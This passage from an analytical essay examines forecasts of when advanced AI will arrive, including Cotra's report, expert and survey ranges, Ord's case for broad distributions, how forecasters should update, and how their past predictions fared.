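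Critics reply that the method was unsound and that its flaws should have been obvious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued at the time that the anchors had no real connection to how people would build AI, and that a new approach might make the calculation irrelevant. He also expected an earlier date, because researchers would keep looking for a faster route if the existing one was slow. Alexander thinks that no such route has appeared, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date.

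Another critic has since compared the report with physicists' back-of-the-envelope calculations. If you multiply five guesses and each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. This works only when every guess is roughly right. The critic points to the evolution anchor, most of which comes from tiny worms called nematodes, as a sign that the process produced meaningless numbers. Averaging a meaningless number with a sensible one doesn't make the result more reliable.

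Alexander replies that the extreme anchors hardly mattered. The highest and lowest cancelled out, and removing every anchor except the most plausible one, based on the human brain, barely changes the model's estimates. This defends the median better than the range. If some anchors were uninformative, so was the width they added, and readers may have trusted the range more because it looked generous.

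The evidence so far suggests that the assumptions about worms harmed the forecast less than the estimate of algorithmic progress did. Soon after publication, the blogger nostalgebraist had given that estimate as an example of how a complicated model could depend on one or two weak numbers. A careful reader could therefore have found the main weakness without rejecting the whole approach. But this defence assumes that more computation leads to transformative AI, which nobody can confirm until such AI arrives.

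Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive is still unresolved, although later data have contradicted some of its inputs. She moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and most forecasters now expect an earlier date than the one in her report. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, before the start of the report's 80% interval, that alone would not show the forecast was badly calibrated, because a well-calibrated forecaster should expect one event in ten to come that early. The growth estimate is stronger evidence against the report than that outcome would be, because it reveals a specific mistake.

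## Expert ranges for the arrival of advanced AI

Cotra's 2020 report gave a wide range for the arrival of advanced AI, and many experts have given others since. Ord and Kokotajlo published full distributions, and groups of experts have given estimates in two large surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine forecasts, runs one of these surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, who answer new questions every month. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, and the institute reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A system counts as AGI if it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the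 useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The other survey is Katja Grace's, published by the research group AI Impacts. In the 2023 edition, AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and showed how much the result depends on the method.

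The table shows years from the date of each forecast. Its last column gives the width ratio of an 80% range. Ranges published at other confidence levels were converted to 80% by assuming a lognormal waiting time.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Median | Range in years | Confidence | Width ratio at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 3 to 100 | 80% | 33 |
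| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 1 to 25 | 80% | 25 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 | 13 to 39 | 50% | about 8 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 | 8 to 87 | 60% | about 38 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2110 | 28 to 820 | 60% | about 170 |
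| AI Impacts survey, 2023, Adamczewski's method | Both questions combined | 2073 | 25 to 80 | 60% | about 6 |

The last three rows come from the same survey, but their ratios range from 6 to 170. The 170 is a rough figure because the lognormal fits the occupations row badly, but even the published 60% range for that row ends 820 years out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's range looks narrow partly because it leaves out doubts about whether AGI will arrive this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the range's dates assume that they will. Multiplying the range's probabilities by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is a rough adjustment, because the typical answers to the two questions may come from different people, but it moves the median from 2050 to the second half of the 2050s. It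 also moves the 90th percentile past 2100, if there is one.

The forecasting website Metaculus pools its users' predicted dates, and in late July 2026 their median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. Ord reproduced the site's pooled curve in his Forethought essay in March and called it very broad, with the same long tail of late dates as Kokotajlo's.

### Forecasts from November 2026

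The newest forecasts are much earlier than most of these. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on the pace of research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the work.

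Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters, who include Kokotajlo, also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

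"35% to 65%" is a range of probabilities for arrival before 2028, so it doesn't belong in the table. But it partly constrains each forecaster's 80% interval, which must start less than 14 months from now and end after 2027, though the end could be 2029 or 2090.

Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated current trends in several ways, which gave dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, or about 3 to 20 months away. This range has no stated confidence level, so it is not a forecast with a width ratio of about 7, though readers could easily mistake it for one. Most of the methods also rely on METR's estimate or on what people at AI companies report about their own work. If those figures are wrong, the dates could all be wrong together.

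METR's researchers said they would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Research that would take two years at the old pace would take about 18 months at the low end of that range and 8 months at the high end. Uncertainty about current speed alone therefore gives a width ratio of 2.3, not counting uncertainty about how much work remains or whether the pace will change.

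Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted the most important parts to protect its trade secrets. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody had built anything close to one by the end of 2028, even with no slowdown.

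### Beside journeys and projects

Ord's 80% range for the arrival of advanced AI has a width ratio of 33, meaning that its upper bound is 33 times its lower bound. The oil price ten years ahead is easier to predict, with a ratio of about 12. The ratio is 4.6 for the time it takes to finish a student thesis, and about 2 for both the cost of a railway and the morning drive from Everett to Seattle.

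This looks bad for AI experts. A contractor who said a bridge would take between 3 and 100 years wouldn't get the job. Ord's range is also hardly narrower than one that uses no evidence about AI. The logarithmic baseline for a wait of 1 to 100 years has an 80% range of about 1.6 to 63 years, so the upper end is about 40 times the lower end.

People may argue for years about whether AI has become transformative, whereas everyone will agree on when a commuter has reached Seattle. Forecasters also have no past arrivals of transformative AI to consult, while a commuter has about 250 drives a year and a road planner has a record of 167 roads. Reference class forecasting needs nine similar cases for an 80% range, so it can't give a range for transformative AI unless the forecaster counts other inventions as similar.

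People with no past cases can still make a crude estimate from how long the wait has lasted so far. Researchers have been trying to build thinking machines since about 1956, or for 70 years. Suppose that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the whole wait from 1956 to success. There is then an 80% chance that between 10% and 90% of the wait is over. If 90% is over, about 8 years remain, and if only 10% is over, 630 years remain. In general, when the wait so far is T, the 80% range for the rest is

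T/9 to 9T

This estimate ignores everything people have learned about AI since 1956, so any expert ought to improve on it. Its width ratio is always 81. Ord's range is considerably narrower, mostly because its upper end is 100 years rather than 630.

The ratios for travel and projects come from actual outcomes, while the ratios for AI come from experts' stated ranges. People's stated ranges are usually too narrow, as the thesis students' were. If the AI experts' ranges are too narrow as well, well-calibrated ranges would be even wider than the ones in the table. Some experts may have widened their ranges to allow for this, but nobody can yet tell whether they widened them enough.

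The large ratios show that AI forecasters know much less about their subject than commuters know about their trip to work. They aren't evidence that the forecasters are bad at their job, since anyone who gave a ratio of 2 for transformative AI would be claiming to know as much about it as commuters know about that trip.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

A standard formula shows how much of a pooled range's width comes from each expert's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between them. Suppose each expert's distribution for the logarithm of the waiting time has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and all the experts get equal weight. Then

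pooled variance = average of s² + variance of m

The first term measures individual uncertainty and the second measures disagreement. Suppose three experts give medians of 4, 12 and 20 years, and each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

| | Median | 80% range | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 4 years | 1.2 to 13 years | 11 |
| Second expert | 12 years | 3.7 to 39 years | 11 |
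| Third expert | 20 years | 6.1 to 65 years | 11 |
| Pooled | 10 years | 2.2 to 42 years | 19 |

Individual uncertainty contributes 0.4², or 0.16, to the pooled variance. The variance of the three means is about 0.085, so disagreement accounts for about a third of the total. If the experts talked until they all agreed on 12 years, the pooled ratio would fall only from 19 to 11. They would need better evidence about AI to narrow it further.

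The pooled range would be wider if the experts disagreed more. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years in 2023. If each forecast had the same spread of 0.4, disagreement would account for about half of the pooled variance, and the pooled ratio would be about 30.

Murphy and colleagues found a similar split in their panel. Averaged over all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in forecasts and disagreement for 51%. Those questions covered topics such as AI's share of working hours and its scores on a mathematics test, so the split for AGI dates may be different. If it were the same on a logarithmic scale, a panel whose members each had a ratio of 11 would have a pooled ratio of about 29. A minister who consulted only one member would therefore greatly underestimate the range of expert opinion.

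Overprecision would change this split. If each expert's spread should be twice as wide, individual uncertainty would contribute four times as much variance and make up about four-fifths of the total. Disagreement among experts may therefore be the smaller source of uncertainty, even though outsiders can see it more easily.

### How the question changes the range

The AI Impacts survey asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance that machines could do every task, and an even chance that they could do every occupation. The median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations, even though an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. People may picture a list of separate things for a computer to do when they read "every task", and surgeons and truck drivers losing their work when they read "every occupation".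 Adamczewski found that the earlier date for tasks has received far more publicity.

The form of the question matters too. The survey asked half of its respondents for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and asked the other half for the probability by a given year. These are the median answers for tasks:

| Asked for years | | Asked for probabilities | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
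| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

People who gave probabilities put a 10% or a 50% chance twice as far in the future as people who gave years. Their forecasts were also later for other milestones. For example, respondents who gave probabilities thought machines had an even chance of being able to do a shop assistant's work by 2043, while about 85% of those who gave years expected an even chance by then or sooner.

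Neither form of the question is clearly the right one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring among the limits of expert surveys. Someone who sees the options "10 years" and "20 years" may treat them as hints about what is reasonable. Until researchers know which form brings out people's real beliefs, readers should treat the gap between the two sets of answers as extra uncertainty.

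The next choice is how to pool the answers. The original analysis averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski took the median instead. The median gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few respondents gave numbers so large that the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 784,000 years.

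Taking the median of the experts' probabilities always gave a more concentrated curve than averaging them. For the early years, the median leaves out a minority who think arrival quite likely, and for the late years, a minority who still think it unlikely. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better method. Averaging seems better for judging how uncertain the experts are as a group, because those minorities account for much of the disagreement.

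One weakness of averaging is that it barely reflects differences between very small probabilities. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the average is still about 5%, although that expert now thinks the event is ten times less likely. With the geometric mean of the odds, the same change would lower the combined probability from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use that method here because it fails when anyone gives a probability of 0% or 100%, and for almost every year many respondents' curves were practically at one of those values.

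Curve-fitting mattered less. Each respondent gave three points, and the original analysis fitted a gamma distribution to them. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 10% chance that the event would take more than 150 years, and the fitted curve badly understated this as 0.02%. But when Adamczewski used flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the pooled result hardly changed.

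A survey question can also measure something slightly different from what readers want to know. In an early round, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of its panel would say in 2030 that each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that rapid progress will be the best description. The institute revised its report after readers objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. In the 2026 question about AGI, forecasters do give a probability, but it is the probability that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If experts take years to agree, the forecast date will be later than the date AGI arrives.

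AI systems may come into wide use long after they are built. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives AI capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives an even chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it arrives. Medians don't add up exactly, but his median for widespread use must be around the mid-2040s. An economist who answered "2044", meaning widespread use, could therefore agree with his 2034 median for capability.

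Even within AI research, forecasters use several milestones. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's April 2026 median for this milestone as mid-2028, about a year before his median for the expert-level system. A newspaper that confused the two milestones would wrongly report these dates as conflicting forecasts.

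### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord argues that most people should stop asking whether timelines are short or long and should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His argument in Forethought has three premises:

1. Well-informed people disagree a lot about when transformative AI will arrive, and have done so for years.
2. You have little reason to trust your own judgment far above theirs.
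3. Many of these people are very unsure themselves.

Experts disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in early 2025 that AI resembling a country full of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Some of this gap comes from different definitions, and Ord thinks that people also talk past each other. One person stresses that AI could transform the world in a few years, another that it will probably take longer, and both statements can be true of the same probability distribution. But experts also disagree when they answer the same question. In the AI Impacts survey, the middle 70% of respondents gave answers from 4% to 75% for the chance that machines could do every task within 20 years.

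This disagreement will probably last, because people interpret the same evidence differently. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, and still expect AGI to take decades, because they doubt that benchmarks measure the abilities that matter. This is a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil, so better test scores alone are unlikely to bring their forecasts closer.

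Ord's claim about trusting your own judgment is easier to attack. He says that people with narrow ranges must think it very unlikely that any of their equals sees things more clearly, although an equal does so about half the time. By symmetry, that figure is right for two people who really are equals. But AI forecasters aren't equals. Some have spent years on the question and others an afternoon, and Anthropic's staff know what is in the redacted parts of METR's report. Their opinions aren't independent either. Mother Jones describes the groups most worried about AI as a small world, so twenty members who agree may have only two or three separate reasons between them.

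80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five groups of experts and finds none of them especially reliable. Anyone who dismisses the experts on these grounds and keeps a narrow range needs some reason to think their own forecast is more reliable than all of the others, and there is hardly any track record of forecasts decades ahead to base that on.

Ord's conclusion also holds if you think you are probably right. Suppose your 80% range is 3 to 12 years and a colleague's is 15 to 60. If you give your distribution an 80% chance of being the one to use and your colleague's a 20% chance, the combined 80% range is about 3 to 30 years. This modest doubt raises your upper bound from 12 years to 30, so the argument works even if you give your colleague's view much less weight than your own. It does require a colleague worth taking seriously, and would fail if you gave their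 distribution only a 2% chance.

Ord gives evidence that individual experts are themselves unsure when advanced AI will arrive. For example, he cites Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early but whose range in March was 25 years wide. He also cites a set of forecasts that Epoch collected in 2023, all with 80% ranges at least 50 years wide. If this is right, a broad distribution makes sense even for people who ignore the disagreement between experts, because anyone who adopts a single expert's forecast also adopts that expert's uncertainty.

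Ord also cites the AI Impacts survey, whose pooled ranges stretch from years to centuries. This is weaker evidence, because pooled ranges reflect disagreement between respondents as well as each respondent's uncertainty. Many respondents were very confident, and at least half of those who gave probabilities said there was a 0% chance that machines could do every occupation within ten years. Amodei's "almost certainly" isn't broad either. Ord's claim is therefore true of many forecasters who have published careful distributions, but less true of experts in general. The confident experts still support his argument in another way, because they add to the disagreement.

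Together, the premises make a good case against narrow ranges, but they don't settle how wide a range should be or where its middle should be. The width depends on whom you include and how much weight each person gets.

### What humility does to the median

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related objection in his 2021 essay on biology-inspired timelines, arguing that being less sure gives you no reason to move your median later rather than earlier. He was responding to Humbali, a character in the essay's dialogue, who calls him overconfident and thinks a humbler person would spread out their probability and so have a later median.

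A simple calculation supports his view. Suppose a lognormal forecast has a median of 10 years and an 80% range of 5 to 20 years. Doubling its spread on the logarithmic scale widens the range to 2.5 to 40 years and leaves the median at 10. The greater uncertainty raises the chance of arrival within five years from 10% to about 26%.

Humbali's mistake is easy to make because the wait can't be shorter than zero. Someone who wants to widen a range of 5 to 20 years by ten years at each end can do so only at the late end. Their median then moves later, but only because they widened the range by a number of years instead of by a ratio.

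In a better version of Humbali's argument, humility means moving part of the way towards a baseline. But the direction then depends on the baseline. The uniform baseline over a century has a median of 50 years, and the logarithmic baseline has a median of 10. A forecaster who expects AI in 25 years would therefore move later by mixing in the uniform baseline and earlier by mixing in the logarithmic one. Humbali would need a reason other than humility to choose a late baseline.

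This objection doesn't affect Ord's case for wide distributions, but it does affect anyone who concludes from his essay that AI will probably take a long time. The median of experts' pooled distributions depends largely on which experts are chosen. The AI Futures forecasts would pull it towards 2027 or 2028, and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would pull it towards 2050 or later. Ord's median of 2038 lies between them and may be a sensible compromise, but someone equally humble who trusted one group more could arrive at a median ten years from his.

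### Whether to aim at early dates anyway

Some of Ord's readers accept his argument about probabilities but still think most work should prepare for advanced AI arriving early, because they expect such work to achieve more. In support of their view, Ord adds that fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than will later, so each person's work may count for more now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk that a slow project will finish too late.

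Let p be the chance of arrival within five years. Suppose that work aimed at early arrival would achieve L times as much, if AI does come early, as work aimed at later arrival would achieve if AI comes late. Ignoring any benefit that either kind of work has in the other case, early work is the better choice when pL is greater than 1 − p, or

L > (1 − p)/p

L has to be above 4 with Ord's p of about 20%, but only about 1 with Kokotajlo's March distribution, which puts p at about 51%. Two people with the same broad distribution can disagree about what to work on because one thinks L is 2 and the other thinks it is 10. Neither Ord nor his critics offer a good way to measure L. It also falls as more people choose early work and the best projects fill up, which is in effect what Ord worries may have happened with people already in the field.

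The formula doesn't account for the harm that work can do. One reader of Ord's essay on LessWrong argued that AI companies use the prospect of advanced AI arriving early to justify racing for the lead, which makes it arrive sooner. If so, some work that would help if timelines are short would do harm if they are long.

Mowshowitz thinks people should prepare both for superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027 and for it taking longer. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback if superintelligence comes later.

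## Judging a forecast before its date arrives

Someone who prepares for both early and late arrival, as Mowshowitz advises, still has to decide how much effort to put into each, and therefore which forecasters to trust. The event will help show which forecasters deserved that trust, but too late to help with planning. Until then, the planner can learn something from each year that passes without the event, from how forecasters revise their dates, and from how well they answer questions that resolve sooner.

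### Quiet years

Kokotajlo's March distribution gives a 28% chance that the expert-level system will exist by January 2029. If another forecaster gives 10% and you trust the two equally, the system's arrival by then would multiply the odds in Kokotajlo's favour by 0.28/0.10, or 2.8, and raise his share of your trust from 50% to 74%. If it doesn't arrive, the multiplier is 0.72/0.90, or 0.8, and his share falls only to 44%. Both forecasters thought the system would probably not arrive by then, so its absence is weak evidence about which of them is right.

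The forecasters have to update too. Each must take the probability they gave to dates that have now passed and spread it over the remaining dates in proportion. If F(t) is the original chance of arrival by date t, and nothing has happened by date s, the new chance of arrival by t is

(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The table applies this to Kokotajlo's March figures, interpolating between his published percentiles and assuming he learns only that the system hasn't arrived.

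| No arrival by | Chance in the next four years | Median | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (as published) | 41% | end of 2030 | 4.8 years |
| January 2029 | 49% | spring 2033 | 4.3 years |
| January 2033 | 35% | 2042 | 9.6 years |
| January 2037 | 16% | 2049 | 12 years |

After almost three years without the event, the forecaster would still expect to wait more than four years. A critic could fairly say that his expected date keeps moving later, but he would not have changed his forecast. From 2033 the expected wait gets longer, because the early dates he thought likely have passed and only the long tail of his forecast remains.

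The more probability a forecaster gave to a period, the more it counts against them if nothing happens in it. If nothing happens, Kokotajlo's odds relative to a rival who was sure that nothing would happen for decades would halve by the end of 2030, but wouldn't fall to a tenth until about 2051. Compared with the sceptic who gave 5% to each presidential term, his share of your trust would drop from 50% to 22% by January 2037. A forecaster whose 80% range was 3 to 5 years would do much worse, because by March 2031 they would have put 90% of their probability on dates that had passed, compared with Kokotajlo's 51%. The odds between them would have shifted about fivefold in Kokotajlo's favour.

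A wide forecast gives little probability to each year, so many years can pass without the event before the forecast looks wrong. For the same reason, the event's arrival supports it less than it supports a narrow forecast that covered the date. If the system did arrive three to five years out, the odds would shift in the narrow forecaster's favour by a factor of about 3.6.

All of this requires people to agree on whether a year was quiet. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organisers of the benchmark on which the model scored 99.9% don't accept the score as proof of AGI. If two people disagree about whether AGI has arrived, one will use the multiplier for arrival and the other the multiplier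 for a quiet year. Quiet years would also count less against the AI Futures forecasts if they followed a deliberate slowdown, because the forecasts assume that there won't be one.

### How much a forecaster should move

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month has a reason to raise it today. Their current probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In March, Kokotajlo gave a 63% chance of arrival by January 2033. By January 2029, that will become either 100%, if the system has arrived (a 28% chance), or 49%, if it hasn't. The weighted average is 0.28 × 100% + 0.72 × 49%, which is 63%.

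The rule applies to probabilities and to the mean date, if there is one, but not to the median. Kokotajlo had a 72% chance of having to move his median later by 2029 if he learned nothing except whether the event had happened. Some drift towards later dates is normal in forecasts of an event that hasn't happened yet. Forecasts of AI have mostly moved earlier over the past decade, so the forecasters must have seen evidence that outweighed the fact that it hadn't arrived yet.

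Economists have turned the rule into a test of how much people change their minds. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure the movement of a probability π by adding up its squared changes, and its uncertainty by π(1 − π):

movement = Σ (π_next − π_now)²

uncertainty removed = π_start(1 − π_start) − π_end(1 − π_end)

For a rational forecaster, movement in the probability π equals the fall in uncertainty on average. Movement in a single step is the squared change, (π_now − π_next)², and uncertainty is π(1 − π). Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2π_now − 1)(π_now − π_next), which averages zero because a rational forecaster's expected change in π is zero. No uncertainty is left once the question resolves, so the expected total movement is π(1 − π) at the starting probability.

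Suppose you toss two coins and forecast whether both will land heads. You start at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin is tails, you drop to 0%, and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, you rise to 50% and then go to 0% or 100%, and the total movement is 5/16. Each happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the starting uncertainty.

Forecasters who swing back and forth without becoming surer of the answer show too much movement. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. In a related experiment, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to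 weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. People forecasting AI see weak evidence nearly every week, such as new models and benchmark scores, so they may be especially prone to excess movement.

The test needs a lot of data to judge one person. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin believe a rational forecaster's total movement will exceed about 1.31 no more than 5% of the time. Someone who moved by ten percentage points every quarter would add only 0.01 each time and take about 33 years to reach 1.31.

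It is even harder to detect when a forecast moves too little, because many small moves in the same direction can be rational. For example, suppose a politician will lose an election if he makes a single gaffe. Each day without one slightly raises his chances, so an observer should keep raising the forecast by small amounts. Similarly, each quiet year should slightly lower a forecast that AI will arrive by a given date.

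### How AI dates have moved

Most published records of AI forecasts give dates rather than probabilities. When a rational forecaster predicts a date, the expected sum of squared revisions to the mean equals the expected fall in the forecaster's variance. A large change in the date is therefore not a sign of irrationality if the forecaster's range was wide, and readers can't judge whether the date has moved too much without knowing that range.

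| Forecast | Median, with the date of the forecast in brackets |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys: machines can do every task | 2061 (2016), 2059 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (December 2024) |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | about 2070 (2020), 2031 (early 2025), 2033 (February 2026), October 2032 (July 2026) |
| Kokotajlo: AI as good as top experts | 2028 (April 2025), December 2030 (January 2026), mid-2029 (April 2026) |
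| Kokotajlo: automated coder | late 2029 (January 2026), mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland: automated coder | early 2032 (January 2026), mid-2030 (April 2026) |

The survey medians come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the latest edition of the survey. AI Impacts published that edition in September 2026, from answers that were almost two years old. Lifland's dates are in *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The early Metaculus dates are approximate. 80,000 Hours says the median was 50 years away in 2020 and moved later by two years during the year ending in February 2026.

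The survey median has moved earlier by 2, 12 and 5 years. The squares of these shifts add up to 173, about the total one would expect from a forecaster with a standard deviation of 13 years. The 2023 survey's pooled 60% range ran from 8 to 87 years, which on a bell curve implies a standard deviation of about 47 years, so the movement is small compared with the uncertainty. This check is rough because it uses medians instead of means and each survey had different respondents, so some of the change between editions may come from who answered. For the latest edition, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses.

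The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is still much larger than any of these revisions. In the latest survey, the median for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the median for tasks, while all the revisions since 2016 add up to 19 years.

Metaculus users made a much larger move, from about 2070 to 2031 in roughly five years. Whether that was unreasonable depends on how sure they were in 2020. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of p should later reach a higher probability q at most p/q of the time, since otherwise the average of the later probabilities would be above p. Suppose the 2020 forecast was lognormal with an 80% range of 10 to 250 years. It gave about 11% to arrival by 2031, so the chance of this later rising to 50% was at most 23%, which would make the move surprising but not discredit the forecaster. If the range had been 25 to 100 years, the forecast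 would have given only 0.3% to arrival by 2031, and the chance of reaching 50% would have been at most about one in 200.

Kokotajlo moved his forecast later by about two and a half years and then earlier by about one and a half. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* opens with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The squares of these shifts add up to 8.5. A lognormal with his March range has a variance of more than 400, mostly because of its tail, so the shifts are well within what the test allows.

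A short run of forecast revisions in one direction is weak evidence of bias. Critics sometimes treat it as proof, arguing that a forecaster who always moves their date earlier should have expected the next move and made it already. That argument is sound when someone could have predicted the move. But even if earlier and later moves were equally likely, three moves would all go the same way a quarter of the time. They needn't be equally likely, either, since a rational forecaster may make many small moves one way and an occasional large one the other way.

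When several groups shift their forecasts in the same direction, their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to, because they were reacting to the same events. The largest change in the surveys came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, so the changes they made to their forecasts in the spring of 2026 are hardly independent.

Extrapolating past revisions can also produce large errors. The Metaculus median moved about eight years earlier per year between 2020 and 2025. Someone who expected that trend to continue would have predicted a 2026 median of 2023, but the median moved later instead. The argument is more useful when forecasters apply it to their own forecasts. Anyone who would bet that their own median will be earlier next year should move it earlier now.

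### Questions with early answers

Revisions show whether forecasters are consistent, but consistent forecasters can still be wrong. To find out whether they understand AI progress, we need to check their predictions on questions that have since been resolved.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks and nearer milestones. The participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. 80,000 Hours notes that the superforecasters' predictions about growth in the computing power used for training also failed.

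The same people forecast when an AI system could pass a two-hour Turing test (holding a conversation that judges can't tell from a human's) along with three other tests. In a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute, the superforecasters' median is 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120, and the experts' is 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2097. If you had trusted the two groups equally, the Olympiad result alone would raise the experts' share of your trust to 79%, because they gave that result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is a lot of weight to put on one question that both groups got badly wrong.

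The institute's current panel has also underestimated AI progress. On a hard coding benchmark, the median expert forecast was 14%, but AI systems scored 33%.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon. METR measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and an AI system's 80% horizon is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time. On 20 April 2026, when the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what the record would be by the end of the year, and the median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose 80% horizon was 3.1 hours.

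The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile with one another. They expected the record to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, doubling every seven months. But their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies a rate of only one doubling in nearly three years after that. Medians from separate questions don't have to fit together, and some experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown. Still, anyone can check for this kind of tension on the day a survey comes out.

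METR updated its measurements on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week may refer to tasks that models complete half the time. If so, we can't compare it directly with the panel's forecasts. But if the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it will be about 14 hours at the end of December, four times the experts' median forecast.

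*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025 and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo added in July that newer data pointed to about 75%. The result also depends on the averaging method. In the first grading, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider that method the worse guide.

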